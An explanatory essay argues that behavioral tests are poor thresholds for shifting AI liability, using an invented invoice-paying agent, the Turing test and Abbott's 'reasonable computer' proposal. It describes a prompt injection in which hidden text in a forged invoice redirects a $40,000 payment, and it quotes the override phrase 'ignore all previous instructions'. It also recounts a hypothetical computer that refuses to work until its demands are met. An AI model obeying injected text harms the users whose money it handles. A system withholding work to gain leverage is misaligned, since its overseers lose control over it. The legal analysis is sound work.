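# Why behavioral capability tests are poor thresholds for shifting liability away from AI developers

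## Who pays for AI harm, and what a test threshold would change

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm. When an AI system injures someone or loses their money, that duty could fall on the developer (the company that built and trained the system), the deployer (the person or company that put it to work, such as a hospital or a taxi operator), or the user. Courts decide such cases using rules that judges developed for careless drivers and faulty machines. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

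Behavioral capability tests judge an AI system only by what it does, such as whether people mistake it for a human, how well it performs a task, or how rarely it crashes. Some proposals would use such a test as a liability threshold, so that passing it changes who must pay for a harm or how much the victim must prove. For example, a statute could make the maker of a driving system pay for every crash until the system crashes less often than the average human driver, and after that only if the victim can show carelessness. The argument against such thresholds is that the tests measure what a system can do, while a liability rule has to settle who could have prevented the harm, who can afford it, and who ends up paying for it.

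### What liability is for

Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, which covers wrongs between people other than breaches of contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists three purposes: compensating injured people, deterring conduct that may cause harm, and punishing wrongdoers. Punishment is a minor concern here, but much of the discussion below depends on a purpose missing from that list, loss spreading, which means dividing a loss among many people. A loss of $40,000 can close a small shop, but a company with a million customers can recover it by charging each customer four cents more.

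A policy can serve some of these purposes without serving the others. A public fund that paid every victim of AI fraud would compensate them and spread the cost, but it would give developers no reason to make the fraud harder to commit.

### An agent pays the wrong invoice

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Before release, the developer gives the agent a trade body's practical exam for accounts clerks, and it scores as well as the average human candidate. A bank, the deployer, then offers the agent to business customers to pay their invoices. A bakery starts using it, and a fraudster emails the bakery an invoice that looks like its flour supplier's but contains new account details in hidden text. The agent follows the hidden text and sends $40,000 to the fraudster, who disappears. The bakery is both the user and the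 victim here, but often the victim is someone else, such as a pedestrian run over by a driverless taxi they never used.

Security researchers call the trick prompt injection. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, works through nearly the same case, with a very small business and invoices under £1,000. It finds that neither of the two British refund schemes fits. Banks must refund a payment the customer did not consent to, but this customer had consented in advance to the agent paying invoices. A scheme that began in October 2024 reimburses customers whom a fraudster has deceived into paying, but here the fraudster deceived the agent.

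American banks have started to protect themselves. Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have all moved to keep outside AI agents from operating customers' accounts, and Bank of America wants to establish who is liable for payments that an AI authorises before lifting its limits (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). In November 2026, Citi rewrote its online user agreement to caution customers against using such agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*). According to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), the banks are telling customers that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

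The bank in the invented case supplies the agent itself, so it would have a harder time making that argument. But its contract with the bakery still applies first. If the terms make the customer responsible for the agent's mistakes, and a court upholds them, the bakery has to seek compensation from the developer instead. If it has no contract with the developer, it has to rely on tort law.

### The grounds for making someone pay

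The usual ground is negligence, liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. A motorist who reads a text message and hits a cyclist is the standard example. The victim has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant fell short of it, that the victim suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the shortfall caused the injury. As for what counts as reasonable, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) names the factors that courts weigh: the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm, and the burden of adequate safeguards. The American judge Learned Hand compressed this in 1947 into a formula. A defendant is careless who omits a precaution when

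B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could screen invoices for hidden text at $200,000 a year, and that without screening it should expect ten frauds a year at $40,000 each. The expected loss is $400,000, so leaving the screen out is negligent. If the screen cost $600,000, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the ten customers would bear the $400,000 themselves.

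Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A demolition firm whose blast cracks a neighbor's wall owes for the wall even if it handled the dynamite perfectly. A strictly liable developer would still leave out the $600,000 screen, because paying $400,000 in damages is cheaper. But the developer would then bear the loss and pass it on to all its customers through its prices, instead of leaving it with ten of them. So the choice between the two standards matters most for harms that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

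Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. A shopper injured by an exploding soda bottle, for example, can recover damages without proving that anyone at the bottling plant was negligent. The shopper must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. American courts once required proof of negligence as well. *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* recounts how hard negligence was to prove and how quickly courts moved to strict liability in the 1960s. A threshold that required victims of high-scoring AI systems to prove negligence would reverse that change for those systems.

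Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. If an employee making deliveries in a company van carelessly hits a parked car, the employer owes for the damage, though ordinarily not if the employee had borrowed the van for a weekend trip. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in one's own name. A corporation has it, so it can own a bank account and be sued.

Even without a test threshold, the bakery faces an obstacle because it has lost only money. The Congressional Research Service observes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses. Product liability is not an obvious alternative, since the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes it as covering injury to a person or to property. A pedestrian with a broken leg would face neither problem, because the injury is physical.

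The bakery cannot sue the agent either. Under current US law, AI systems have no legal personhood and courts cannot impose damages on software, according to a law firm's analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal initiative, reads English law the same way in a statement summarised in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Making an AI system liable for the harm it causes, or reducing its developer's liability because it passed a test, would therefore require a change in the law.

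Air Canada has tried to shift liability to an AI system under existing law. Its website chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Airline staff later refused, and he claimed the $880 difference in price, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", according to Pinsent Masons, and held the airline responsible in 2024.

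### Three kinds of test

An imitation test checks whether people can tell the system from a human. It descends from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the machine. For the invoice agent, the test might be whether suppliers who correspond with it believe they are dealing with a clerk. An agent could pass this test and still be bad at spotting forged invoices.

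Capacity and task tests check whether a system can do things such as plan, reason about consequences, or pass a professional exam. The clerks' exam is one of these tests. It is closer to the job than an imitation test, but the examiners choose the questions and conditions, and a fraudster can use ones they didn't test.

Accident rates are measured in actual use. For cars, the measure might be crashes per million miles compared with human drivers, and for the agent it would be misdirected payments per million compared with human clerks. This is the only one of the three that counts actual harm, so it is the most serious candidate for a liability threshold. But an accident rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular error was easy to prevent. An agent that misdirects half as many payments as human clerks has still misdirected the bakery's, and a cheap screen might have stopped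 that payment.

### What the bakery must prove, before and after

To isolate the effect of a threshold, suppose that a legislature has removed the other obstacles. A statute makes developers of payment agents strictly liable for money their agents misdirect, lost money counts as an injury, and the bank's terms exempt the bank from liability. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would have done part of this. As AI Frontiers describes it, developers would have been liable whenever the AI's act would count as negligent or intentional in a human, even if they had taken considerable care. But the bill protected only people who were not using the system, so it would not have covered the bakery.

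A further clause in the invented statute could apply a different rule once an agent has passed the clerks' exam at human level. The legislature could write that rule in three ways. It could make the agent the defendant instead of the company. It could loosen the liability standard, from strict liability to negligence or from negligence to recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Or it could grant the developer full immunity.

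| Rule after the exam | Whom the bakery sues | What it must prove | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (no change) | The developer | The agent misdirected the payment, and the bakery lost the money | $40,000 |
| New defendant | The agent | Whatever the law counts as a wrong by an agent | What the agent owns or its insurance covers, possibly nothing |
| Negligence | The developer | The developer omitted reasonable care, and this caused the loss | $40,000 |
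| Recklessness | The developer | The developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway | $40,000, and perhaps punitive damages |
| Full immunity | Not the developer | That the developer does not qualify for the immunity | Nothing, unless the immunity fails |

If the agent replaces the developer as defendant, the bakery's case may be no harder to win, but the award would be harder to collect. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay what a court awards, and a program that owns nothing is judgment-proof. A legislature could require the developer to fund an account or buy insurance for the agent, and the bakery could then recover up to the limit of the account or policy. The legislature could also keep the developer liable alongside the agent, in which case the bakery would lose nothing by the change.

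Under a move to negligence, the bakery could still recover the full $40,000, but proving its claim would cost more. It would need to show what the developer knew about hidden text, which safeguards it considered, and what they would have cost, and nearly all of that evidence is in the developer's files. If lawyers and an expert witness cost $30,000 and the bakery has a 50 percent chance of winning, the claim has an expected value of 0.5 × $40,000 − $30,000, or minus $10,000, because each side in the United States ordinarily pays its own lawyers. A sensible owner would drop it. Under strict liability, with $5,000 in costs and a 90 percent chance of winning, the same claim has an expected value of $31,000. For a loss of this size, a negligence standard can therefore work much like immunity, although victims with large losses, or many victims with small losses suing together, could still afford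 to prove negligence.

Proof may also be hard to find, however much a victim spends looking for it. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, though nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School whom Farrar interviewed, expects agents to split a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human could easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. This would be a much bigger problem for a victim who must identify somebody's careless act than for one who need only show where the money went.

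To prove recklessness, the bakery would need evidence of the developer's state of mind. It would have to find something like an internal memo warning that hidden text had redirected one in five test payments, and then show that managers released the agent anyway. Because liability would depend on what the developer knew, the developer would also have a reason not to run that test.

Full immunity would prevent the bakery from recovering its loss from the developer. If the immunity covers only the developer, the bakery can still turn to the bank, subject to the bank's terms. If it covers the bank too, the bakery bears the loss unless somebody catches the fraudster. California's SB 813, cited in AI Frontiers, proposed a similar shield against liability claims for developers that comply with third-party standards. Because immunity would depend on the exam, the parties would fight over the exam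 itself. The bakery's lawyers would want to know whether the version of the agent that passed was the one that paid the invoice in March, and whether the exam had included any forged invoices.

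## Imitation and capacity tests as a route to legal personhood

Before the bakery could sue the agent instead of the developer, lawmakers would have to make the agent a legal person. Legal scholars have argued for more than thirty years about when a machine should qualify, and many would judge it by its behavior. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that they often invoke Alan Turing's imitation game, even though it is no longer a serious technical measure of AI.

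### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) based his test on a parlor game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, questions them both, ideally by teleprinter to hide their voices, and then decides which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although insisting that she is the woman helps little because the man can say the same. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. A machine passes what is now called the Turing test if the interrogator can't reliably tell it from a human.

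Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" Settling it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. The imitation game gave him a question that an experiment could answer, but he was not trying to decide who should hold rights or pay damages.

### How lawyers adopted it

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, brought the game into that debate. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) sets out two imaginary cases. In the first, a program helps a human trustee invest trust money and pay the income to beneficiaries. The program invests better than the human, so people who set up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually somebody wants to save the human's fee by appointing the program as trustee.

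Solum asks whether a program could handle every kind of trust, because anyone who may serve as trustee of a simple trust may also serve for the most complicated one. The program would need to respond to unexpected events, judge what is fair between beneficiaries, and decide whether to settle a lawsuit. For example, a trust's terms might tell the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and a poor program would keep buying them at a reduced price after the revolution. Solum thinks a machine that could pass the Turing test could deal with this, because an interrogator could describe the bonds and see whether the reply made sense. He treats a pass as more than enough, since a program might be a good trustee and still have nothing intelligent to say about baseball. The program would gain only a modest legal status, which would let it hold the trust's property in its own name.

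In the second case, an AI with humanlike intellect goes to court and claims that nobody may own it under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The Turing test hardly matters here, and Solum says only that such machines would "perhaps" pass it. He leaves the decision to judges and juries, whom he expects to rely on their everyday dealings with AI systems. He thinks philosophical doubts would carry little weight in court if people had good practical reasons to treat those systems as conscious. If it won, the AI would gain constitutional rights for its own sake, which is much more than a trusteeship would give it.

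Hubbard, in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), offers something closer to a checklist. He imagines a university's computer system announcing that it is a person. It offers the staff 70 percent of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep, and it refuses to work until they agree. Hubbard would grant its claim if its behavior showed three capacities:

- It can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication, at the level of an ordinary human.
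- It has a sense of itself as a lasting individual and cares about carrying out a plan for its life. The plan can be humble. Hubbard borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the example of someone who likes counting blades of grass, and would accept the same from a machine.
- It can live in a community with others on the basis of mutual self-interest. It has to understand what people expect from the arrangement and respond rationally, but it needn't care about them or have a sense of justice.

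A machine that passed Hubbard's test would have a prima facie right to own itself, which could be denied only for a very good independent reason. The reason he takes most seriously is the danger that machines might displace humans as the dominant species. He leaves open whether machines would also have voting and other civil rights. He doesn't address how the test would be administered, and he concedes that it is abstract and would require arbitrary lines. These limitations are forgivable in an exploratory article about the distant future, but a statute that shifted liability based on such a test would need an examiner and a pass mark.

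Osborne (2021), in *Personhood for Synthetic Beings*, adds a requirement of "substantive personality" (which covers individuality and creativity) to Hubbard's test. Osborne then considers four possible legal outcomes for a machine that passes, ranging from no personhood, through treatment as a corporation, to full human civil rights. So even with an agreed test, someone must still decide which legal status a machine that passes should have.

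Solum and Hubbard both asked what a machine might deserve or be fit to do. Neither aimed to release its maker from liability, and Solum mentions in passing that the manufacturer of a malfunctioning expert system may already be responsible under product liability law.

### A machine passes

When Hubbard wrote, no machine had passed the Turing test with experienced judges. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a simplified Turing test in which each participant talked for five minutes with either a human or a machine. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real humans and 22 percent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

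A year later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the same researchers (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's three-player format, which is probably harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. They ran the study with 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated it with 158 people recruited through the website Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with one human and one AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

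Some of the models received only a basic prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background about the experiment. Others also received a persona. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints the wording of the persona, a 19-year-old who was "a bit nerdy and introverted", liked video games, didn't try very hard to convince anyone, and didn't pretend to know a lot. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

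| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so interrogators in both groups judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The experiment was careful, and its hypotheses were preregistered. Developers have since released much stronger models, so there is little point in disputing that machines can pass this kind of test.

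It is less clear what the score measures. GPT-4o is a far more capable program than ELIZA, which mostly turned users' statements back into questions, yet interrogators judged the two to be human about equally often. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, and as an exacting measure of its ability to deceive. An ability to deceive people would be a poor reason to reduce the developer's liability.

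Suppose the invented payment statute used this test instead of the clerks' exam, with a pass mark of 50 percent. GPT-4.5 would fail with the basic prompt and pass with the persona. A developer could therefore shed its liability by adding a description of a shy teenager to the prompt, even though the underlying model would be the same and the agent would be no better at spotting forged invoices.

The conversations also rarely tested for the weakness that cost the bakery its money. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the system to ignore all previous instructions. The hidden text in the forged invoice works in a similar way. But few interrogators tried this. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Solum's confidence in the test depended on the interrogator thinking to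 ask about the Russian bonds.

A defender of imitation tests could reasonably ask for a harder test, in which expert interrogators question the system for days. Passing it would be decent evidence of competence, and Solum's argument about the trustee would have force.

### Knowing a duty and being bound by it

An agent can explain a rule correctly in conversation and still not follow it. Suppose the agent spends a day with an expert examiner and correctly explains that a clerk should telephone the supplier before accepting new account details. The examiner has learned what the agent says about telephoning suppliers, but not whether it telephones them. That would be true even if the agent understood the rule perfectly, so the bakery doesn't need the philosopher John Searle's argument that such answers don't show understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese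 follows an English rule book for matching symbols, and the replies are so good that everyone outside believes a Chinese speaker is in the room. Solum doubts that judges and juries would have much patience with this argument.

People who know the rules can still embezzle, but a human clerk who might lose her job or her savings has a reason to follow them. Chesterman points out that a fine would shape an AI system's behavior only if its programming made it pursue economic gain. Hubbard's third capacity is more relevant to liability than anything Turing's game tests, because a system that bargains out of self-interest has something to lose. Yet Hubbard also cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart on people who obey only from fear of punishment and are willing to disobey when they can evade it. A payment agent with the same motive would be careful mainly where someone was checking its work.

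Solum also considers the objection that an AI could not be responsible because it has no money, and answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. This seems right for losses caused by carelessness. He is less sure about deliberate wrongs, which insurance may not cover. He assumes that the AI trustee in his example could not steal, but allows in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative.

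But the insurance does not depend on the test. A legislature could require a policy for ELIZA, and people harmed by ELIZA would be as well protected as people harmed by a machine that had passed. Admiralty courts, as Solum himself mentions, can bring proceedings against a ship and find it "guilty", and they do so without testing whether the ship can hold a conversation.

### Usefulness, desert and the android fallacy

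Chesterman distinguishes between instrumental and inherent reasons for legal personhood, which helps explain why a conversation test entered this debate. An instrumental reason is that personhood would be useful to other people. Corporations are the usual example, because investors, suppliers and victims can all deal with a single entity. An inherent reason is that the entity deserves recognition, as a human being does. Chesterman finds that people usually argue for AI personhood on instrumental grounds, for instance that there must be somebody to blame when things go wrong, but their examples assume that a machine indistinguishable from a human ought to have a similar status. The European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of "electronic persons" that would make good the damage they cause was instrumental.

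Passing the Turing test could only be relevant to whether an AI system deserves legal personhood. Whether it would be useful to make the payment agent a defendant depends on who would fund it and what the developer would do once released from liability. Chesterman warns that companies would have an incentive to transfer risk to such a defendant to shield themselves. His *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that neither desert nor usefulness is yet a sufficient reason to grant personhood. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems persons, but none has to, and for now all should refrain.

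The same chapter cites Neil Richards and William Smart on the "android fallacy", the temptation to treat any system that behaves socially as a moral agent. There is good evidence that people do this. Some of ELIZA's users insisted that it had understood them even after hearing how it worked. Hubbard, who favors judging machines by behavior, reports that people apply gender stereotypes to computers based on the computer's voice. Hubbard also reports that researchers working with a robot called Cog felt that a conscious observer was present when its eyes followed their hands, though they knew it had no capacity for consciousness. Jurors would presumably be no more resistant. A chatty agent with a name and an apologetic manner could draw their attention away from the managers who decided not to pay for a screen against hidden text.

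### Protection and burdens

Legal personhood combines protections, such as those against being owned or destroyed, with duties, including the duty to pay for harm. Lawmakers can grant the protections without imposing the duties, or the reverse. Solum observes that infants have constitutional rights without the usual legal liabilities, and Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties. Conversely, Solum suggests that lawmakers could make a tree liable for its falling branches, simply to induce somebody to call the tree trimmers. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) concentrates on autonomous machines. The question of duties is interesting mainly for these machines, because when a person directly controls a machine, there is little doubt about whose act it was.

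Evidence that an AI system deserves legal protection may be useless for deciding whether to make it liable. Solum's key question for constitutional rights is whether an AI could experience its life as a good to itself. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the usual criteria for natural personhood, the kind that humans have, and judge that current language models do not meet them. To decide whether to impose a duty to pay, lawmakers need to know whether the duty would make anyone more careful and whether victims would collect. If an AI system could suffer but owned nothing, making it the defendant would help no one. A system that felt nothing could still compensate victims if it carried $10 million of insurance.

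Protective status might leave victims slightly worse off, because a state cannot revoke a natural person's legal status the way it can dissolve a corporation. Alexander and Simon argue that under US law the authorities could still switch off a dangerous AI that had natural personhood, provided they stored it in a form that could be restarted. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify, whereas the owner of an ordinary faulty program can delete it immediately.

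### The charge of prejudice

Defenders of behavioral tests can answer much of this well by pointing out that people have no other way of judging each other. In Solum's imagined trial, the owner's lawyer says that the AI merely acts as if it were conscious. The AI's lawyer answers that the same doubt applies to one's neighbor, whose consciousness nobody can check directly either. Hubbard adds that a psychopath who lacks empathy is still a person, and that airplanes fly even though they don't fly like birds. To him, accepting behavior as proof in humans but rejecting the same behavior in machines looks like speciesism, an arbitrary preference for one's own species.

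This reply is largely persuasive about rights, because behavior is most of the evidence anyone will ever have, and keeping a conscious being as property would be a terrible mistake. But modern language models weaken the comparison with the neighbor. People believe a neighbor who reports pain partly because the neighbor has a similar body and brain. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model can produce the words of someone in pain whether or not it feels anything. In the same way, GPT-4.5 passed for a teenager when given Jones and Bergen's persona prompt. Hubbard's test is less vulnerable to this problem than Turing's, because a machine that pursued its own plan for years against its owner's wishes would be harder to dismiss as a mimic. Behavior can therefore count toward rights, but only if nobody scripted it.

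The reply is much less useful to a developer that wants to escape liability. Treating the agent exactly like a human clerk would not release the company that uses it, because employers are already liable for the carelessness of their human employees. If a bus driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the bus company is liable even if the driver did very well on the license exam.

A developer might answer that it is more like the college that trained the clerk than the clerk's employer, and nobody sues the college. That comparison would be fairly close if the developer sold the agent outright and kept no control over it. But a college doesn't own its graduates or collect a fee for every invoice they pay, and it can't rewrite their instructions overnight. Solum discusses a man with an implanted device that lets someone else control his actions, and says courts would not hold him liable for what the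 device made him do, unless perhaps he had volunteered for it and could have foreseen the result. A developer that can retrain its agent or change its instructions has similar control over it. Equal treatment would then suggest that the developer should pay.

Copying also makes an AI agent harder to compare with a human defendant, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the agent at once and delete any of them. Hubbard asks which copy would be liable for a wrong that the original committed, and whether a machine should be punished for a crime after someone has erased its memory of it. He has no settled answer, and the bakery would need one before it could name the defendant.

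Hubbard's own proposal would also have drawbacks for developers. A machine that passed his test would own itself, and its maker could no longer reprogram it without its consent. He allows that the machine might first have to repay the cost of building it. After that, it could keep its earnings and work for someone else.

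## "Safer than a person" tests as a route to a lighter standard

A developer can seek lighter liability without making its system a legal person. It can remain the defendant and argue for leniency because its system does less harm than the people who used to do the work. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes that courts judge an autonomous system's accidents under negligence if its supplier shows by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that the system is safer on average than a person. Otherwise, strict liability would continue to apply. "Supplier" covers manufacturers, retailers and others in the chain of sale, so it includes the developer.

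Abbott objects that current law treats the same accident differently depending on whether a human or a machine was driving. Courts hold a human driver liable only for negligence, but they hold the maker of a driving system strictly liable for a defect. If a human and a machine otherwise cost a business the same, this difference in liability would favor using the human. Abbott argues that when the machine is safer, law meant to prevent accidents has the opposite effect.

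### Three crane accidents

Abbott uses three imaginary accidents to show which machines would qualify:

1. A crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby. The operator was careless and is liable in negligence, and the employer may be too.
2. A crane tips over onto a passerby while its operator is using it normally. The manufacturer and retailer are strictly liable, however carefully the manufacturer built it.
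3. An unmanned crane, run by a computer, mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby.

Current law treats the unmanned crane as a defective product, like the crane that tipped over. Abbott thinks the computer is more like the careless operator, because it was doing a person's job and made the kind of mistake a person makes. He would therefore apply negligence to the unmanned crane, as long as its computer is safer on average than a human operator.

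Abbott's criterion is whether the system works out for itself how to do a task that a person could reasonably do, regardless of whether it follows fixed rules or uses a neural network that its own programmers can't predict. In a driverless taxi, the driving software would qualify for the lighter standard but the engine would not, because no person could do what an engine does.

The court would then judge the machine's act rather than its design. This makes Abbott's version of negligence much easier for victims to prove than the ordinary kind, which would require the bakery to search through the developer's files. Under Abbott's rule, the bakery would only need to show that a careful clerk would have telephoned the flour supplier before paying into a new account. In a later book chapter, Abbott adds that judging the activity would be simpler to administer.

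The supplier would still pay any damages. Abbott considers making the machine's owner pay instead, but owners are often the victims, and manufacturers are better able to improve safety.

A supplier could also lose the lighter standard. Suppose Tesla presents evidence that its cars will cause one death every 200 million miles, and the plaintiffs show that they have actually caused one every 50 million. Strict liability would return. Abbott rejects a softer rule that would protect a manufacturer as long as it believed in good faith that its cars were safe, partly because manufacturers might then monitor them less aggressively. (How many miles it takes to establish such a rate is a separate problem.)

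### Replacing drivers or improving machines

Abbott concedes that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to make their products safer. He argues that at some point it is worth weakening that incentive to get more people to switch to machines. In his example, a human driver kills one person every 100 million miles, a machine kills one every billion, and an improved machine kills one every 10 billion. The example assumes two vehicles that each drive 10 billion miles.

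| Vehicles on the road | Deaths |
|---|---|
| One human, one machine | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| One human, one machine improved tenfold | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| Two machines, neither improved | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The arithmetic is correct and usefully shows that people cause most of the deaths while they still do much of the driving. But it depends on the assumptions that both vehicles drive equally far in similar conditions, that society has to choose between improving the machine and replacing the human, and that machines stay as safe when their suppliers face less liability. The last assumption is fairly harmless, since two machines that were each five times as dangerous would still kill only 100 people, fewer than the original 110.

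The case for the lighter standard depends most on the assumption that it would persuade the human driver to switch. If nobody switches and suppliers become a little less careful, deaths go up. The case also weakens as drivers switch. Once machines drive both vehicles, there is no human driver left to replace, but a tenfold improvement would still cut deaths from 20 to 2.

### Does strict liability discourage safer machines?

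Suppose that suppliers pay for every accident their machines cause, while human drivers pay only for the share q that courts find negligent. This is harsher on suppliers than real product liability, which requires a defect. If damages per accident are the same, machines bear less liability than humans whenever

m < q × h,

where m is the machine's accident rate and h is the human rate.

Abbott's machine is ten times safer than a person. Over 10 billion miles, human drivers cause 100 deaths and, if q = 0.5, pay for 50 of them. The machine causes 10 deaths, and under strict liability its supplier pays for all 10. That is a fifth of the human drivers' liability, so strict liability would still favor the switch to the machine in Abbott's own example.

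His argument works better for machines that are only slightly safer than people. A machine that caused 80 deaths over the same distance would save 20 lives, but its supplier would pay for 80 deaths while human drivers would pay for 50. With q = 0.5, a supplier pays for more deaths than human drivers would whenever its machine's accident rate is between half the human rate and the full human rate. Machines in that range may well be the first on the market, when a little encouragement would be most useful.

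The value of q could also be lower than 0.5. A careless driver who dies hitting a tree owes nobody damages for his own death, but if software killed a passenger the same way, its supplier could owe damages. Many drivers also have too little insurance to pay for a death in full. If q were 0.1, a machine ten times safer would only break even. But Abbott cites a government finding that 94 percent of crashes involve human error. Not every error is negligent, but the finding gives little reason to think that most crashes are nobody's fault.

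Abbott himself expects that once self-driving cars are significantly safer than human drivers, insurance premiums will fall for the cars and perhaps rise for human drivers. He argues that a negligence standard would lower the cars' premiums further. That seems right, but the safest machines would be cheaper to insure even without it.

### Judging people against machines

In the other half of Abbott's proposal, courts would judge human defendants by what a "reasonable computer" would have done, once machines are safer than people and practical to use. Suppose a motorist driving at 40 miles per hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If a computer would have stopped the same car in about 100 feet, the motorist would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. The standard would not apply if no suitable system was available, if the system was prohibitively expensive,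 or if there was an overriding reason not to use one, such as a regulation requiring a human driver. Abbott accepts that the rule would make people essentially strictly liable for their accidents.

This half of the proposal removes much of the need for the lighter standard. If a machine would have avoided 90 of the 100 deaths that human drivers cause, q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so human drivers would pay for 90 deaths and the strictly liable supplier for 10. Businesses would have a strong reason to automate, and the machine's victims would keep their claims. The incentive to automate would probably be weaker for machines that are only slightly safer, because they would have avoided fewer of the human drivers' accidents.

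The rule would be hard on people, though. Horst Eidenmüller, an Oxford law professor, warns in Oxford Law Blogs' *Law and Autonomous Systems Series* that standards based on superhuman machines could eventually shut people out of ordinary activities, such as driving or even going for a walk. In Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, Amelie Sophie Berz argues that better average performance isn't enough under English law to oblige a doctor to use an AI diagnostic device, because the doctor may not know whether the patients in the device's test data resembled their own patient.

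Eidenmüller would keep strict liability for autonomous cars even when they outperform humans. One of his reasons is that it is hard to determine how much care is efficient for such a machine. Another is that only strict liability affects how much the machine gets used. For example, a fleet of driverless taxis might circle the city empty while waiting for passengers. Under negligence, a supplier whose taxis drive carefully pays nothing for the accidents that the extra miles cause. Strict liability makes the supplier pay for them, which gives it a reason to park the taxis.

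Governments can also encourage automation without taking claims away from victims. Abbott lists research grants, prizes, tax breaks and vouchers for people who trade in conventional cars, modeled on an American scheme that gave drivers $3,500 to $4,500 toward a new vehicle. He prefers the move to negligence partly because it needs no government funding. But if courts found negligence in only five of the machine's 10 deaths, the other five families would bear their own losses, whereas vouchers would spread the cost across all taxpayers.

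Abbott answers that most consumers would rather avoid an accident than have better odds of compensation afterward. They surely would, but they only have to choose between the two if strict liability would keep the safer machine off the road, and it probably wouldn't if the machine were ten times safer than a person.

### What an average hides

Abbott would compare the system's overall record with that of people. If self-driving cars crashed less often than people overall but hit white cars more often, the lighter standard would still apply when one hit a white car. He thinks fewer collisions overall justify more collisions with white cars, as long as those aren't unusually harmful. The standard would also apply in the rain to a car that is ten times safer than a person on average but only half as safe as a person in those conditions. Abbott's reasons are that users may not know in advance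 when the machine will do worse than they would, and that manufacturers may not control when people use it.

Abbott uses the average only to decide which standard applies, so the victim can still win by showing that a careful person would have avoided the accident. He expects that the manufacturer of the car that drives badly in the rain would probably still be liable for its crashes. He says there will likely also be liability if diagnostic software that is good overall but poor at finding lung cancer misses a cancer that a physician should have found.

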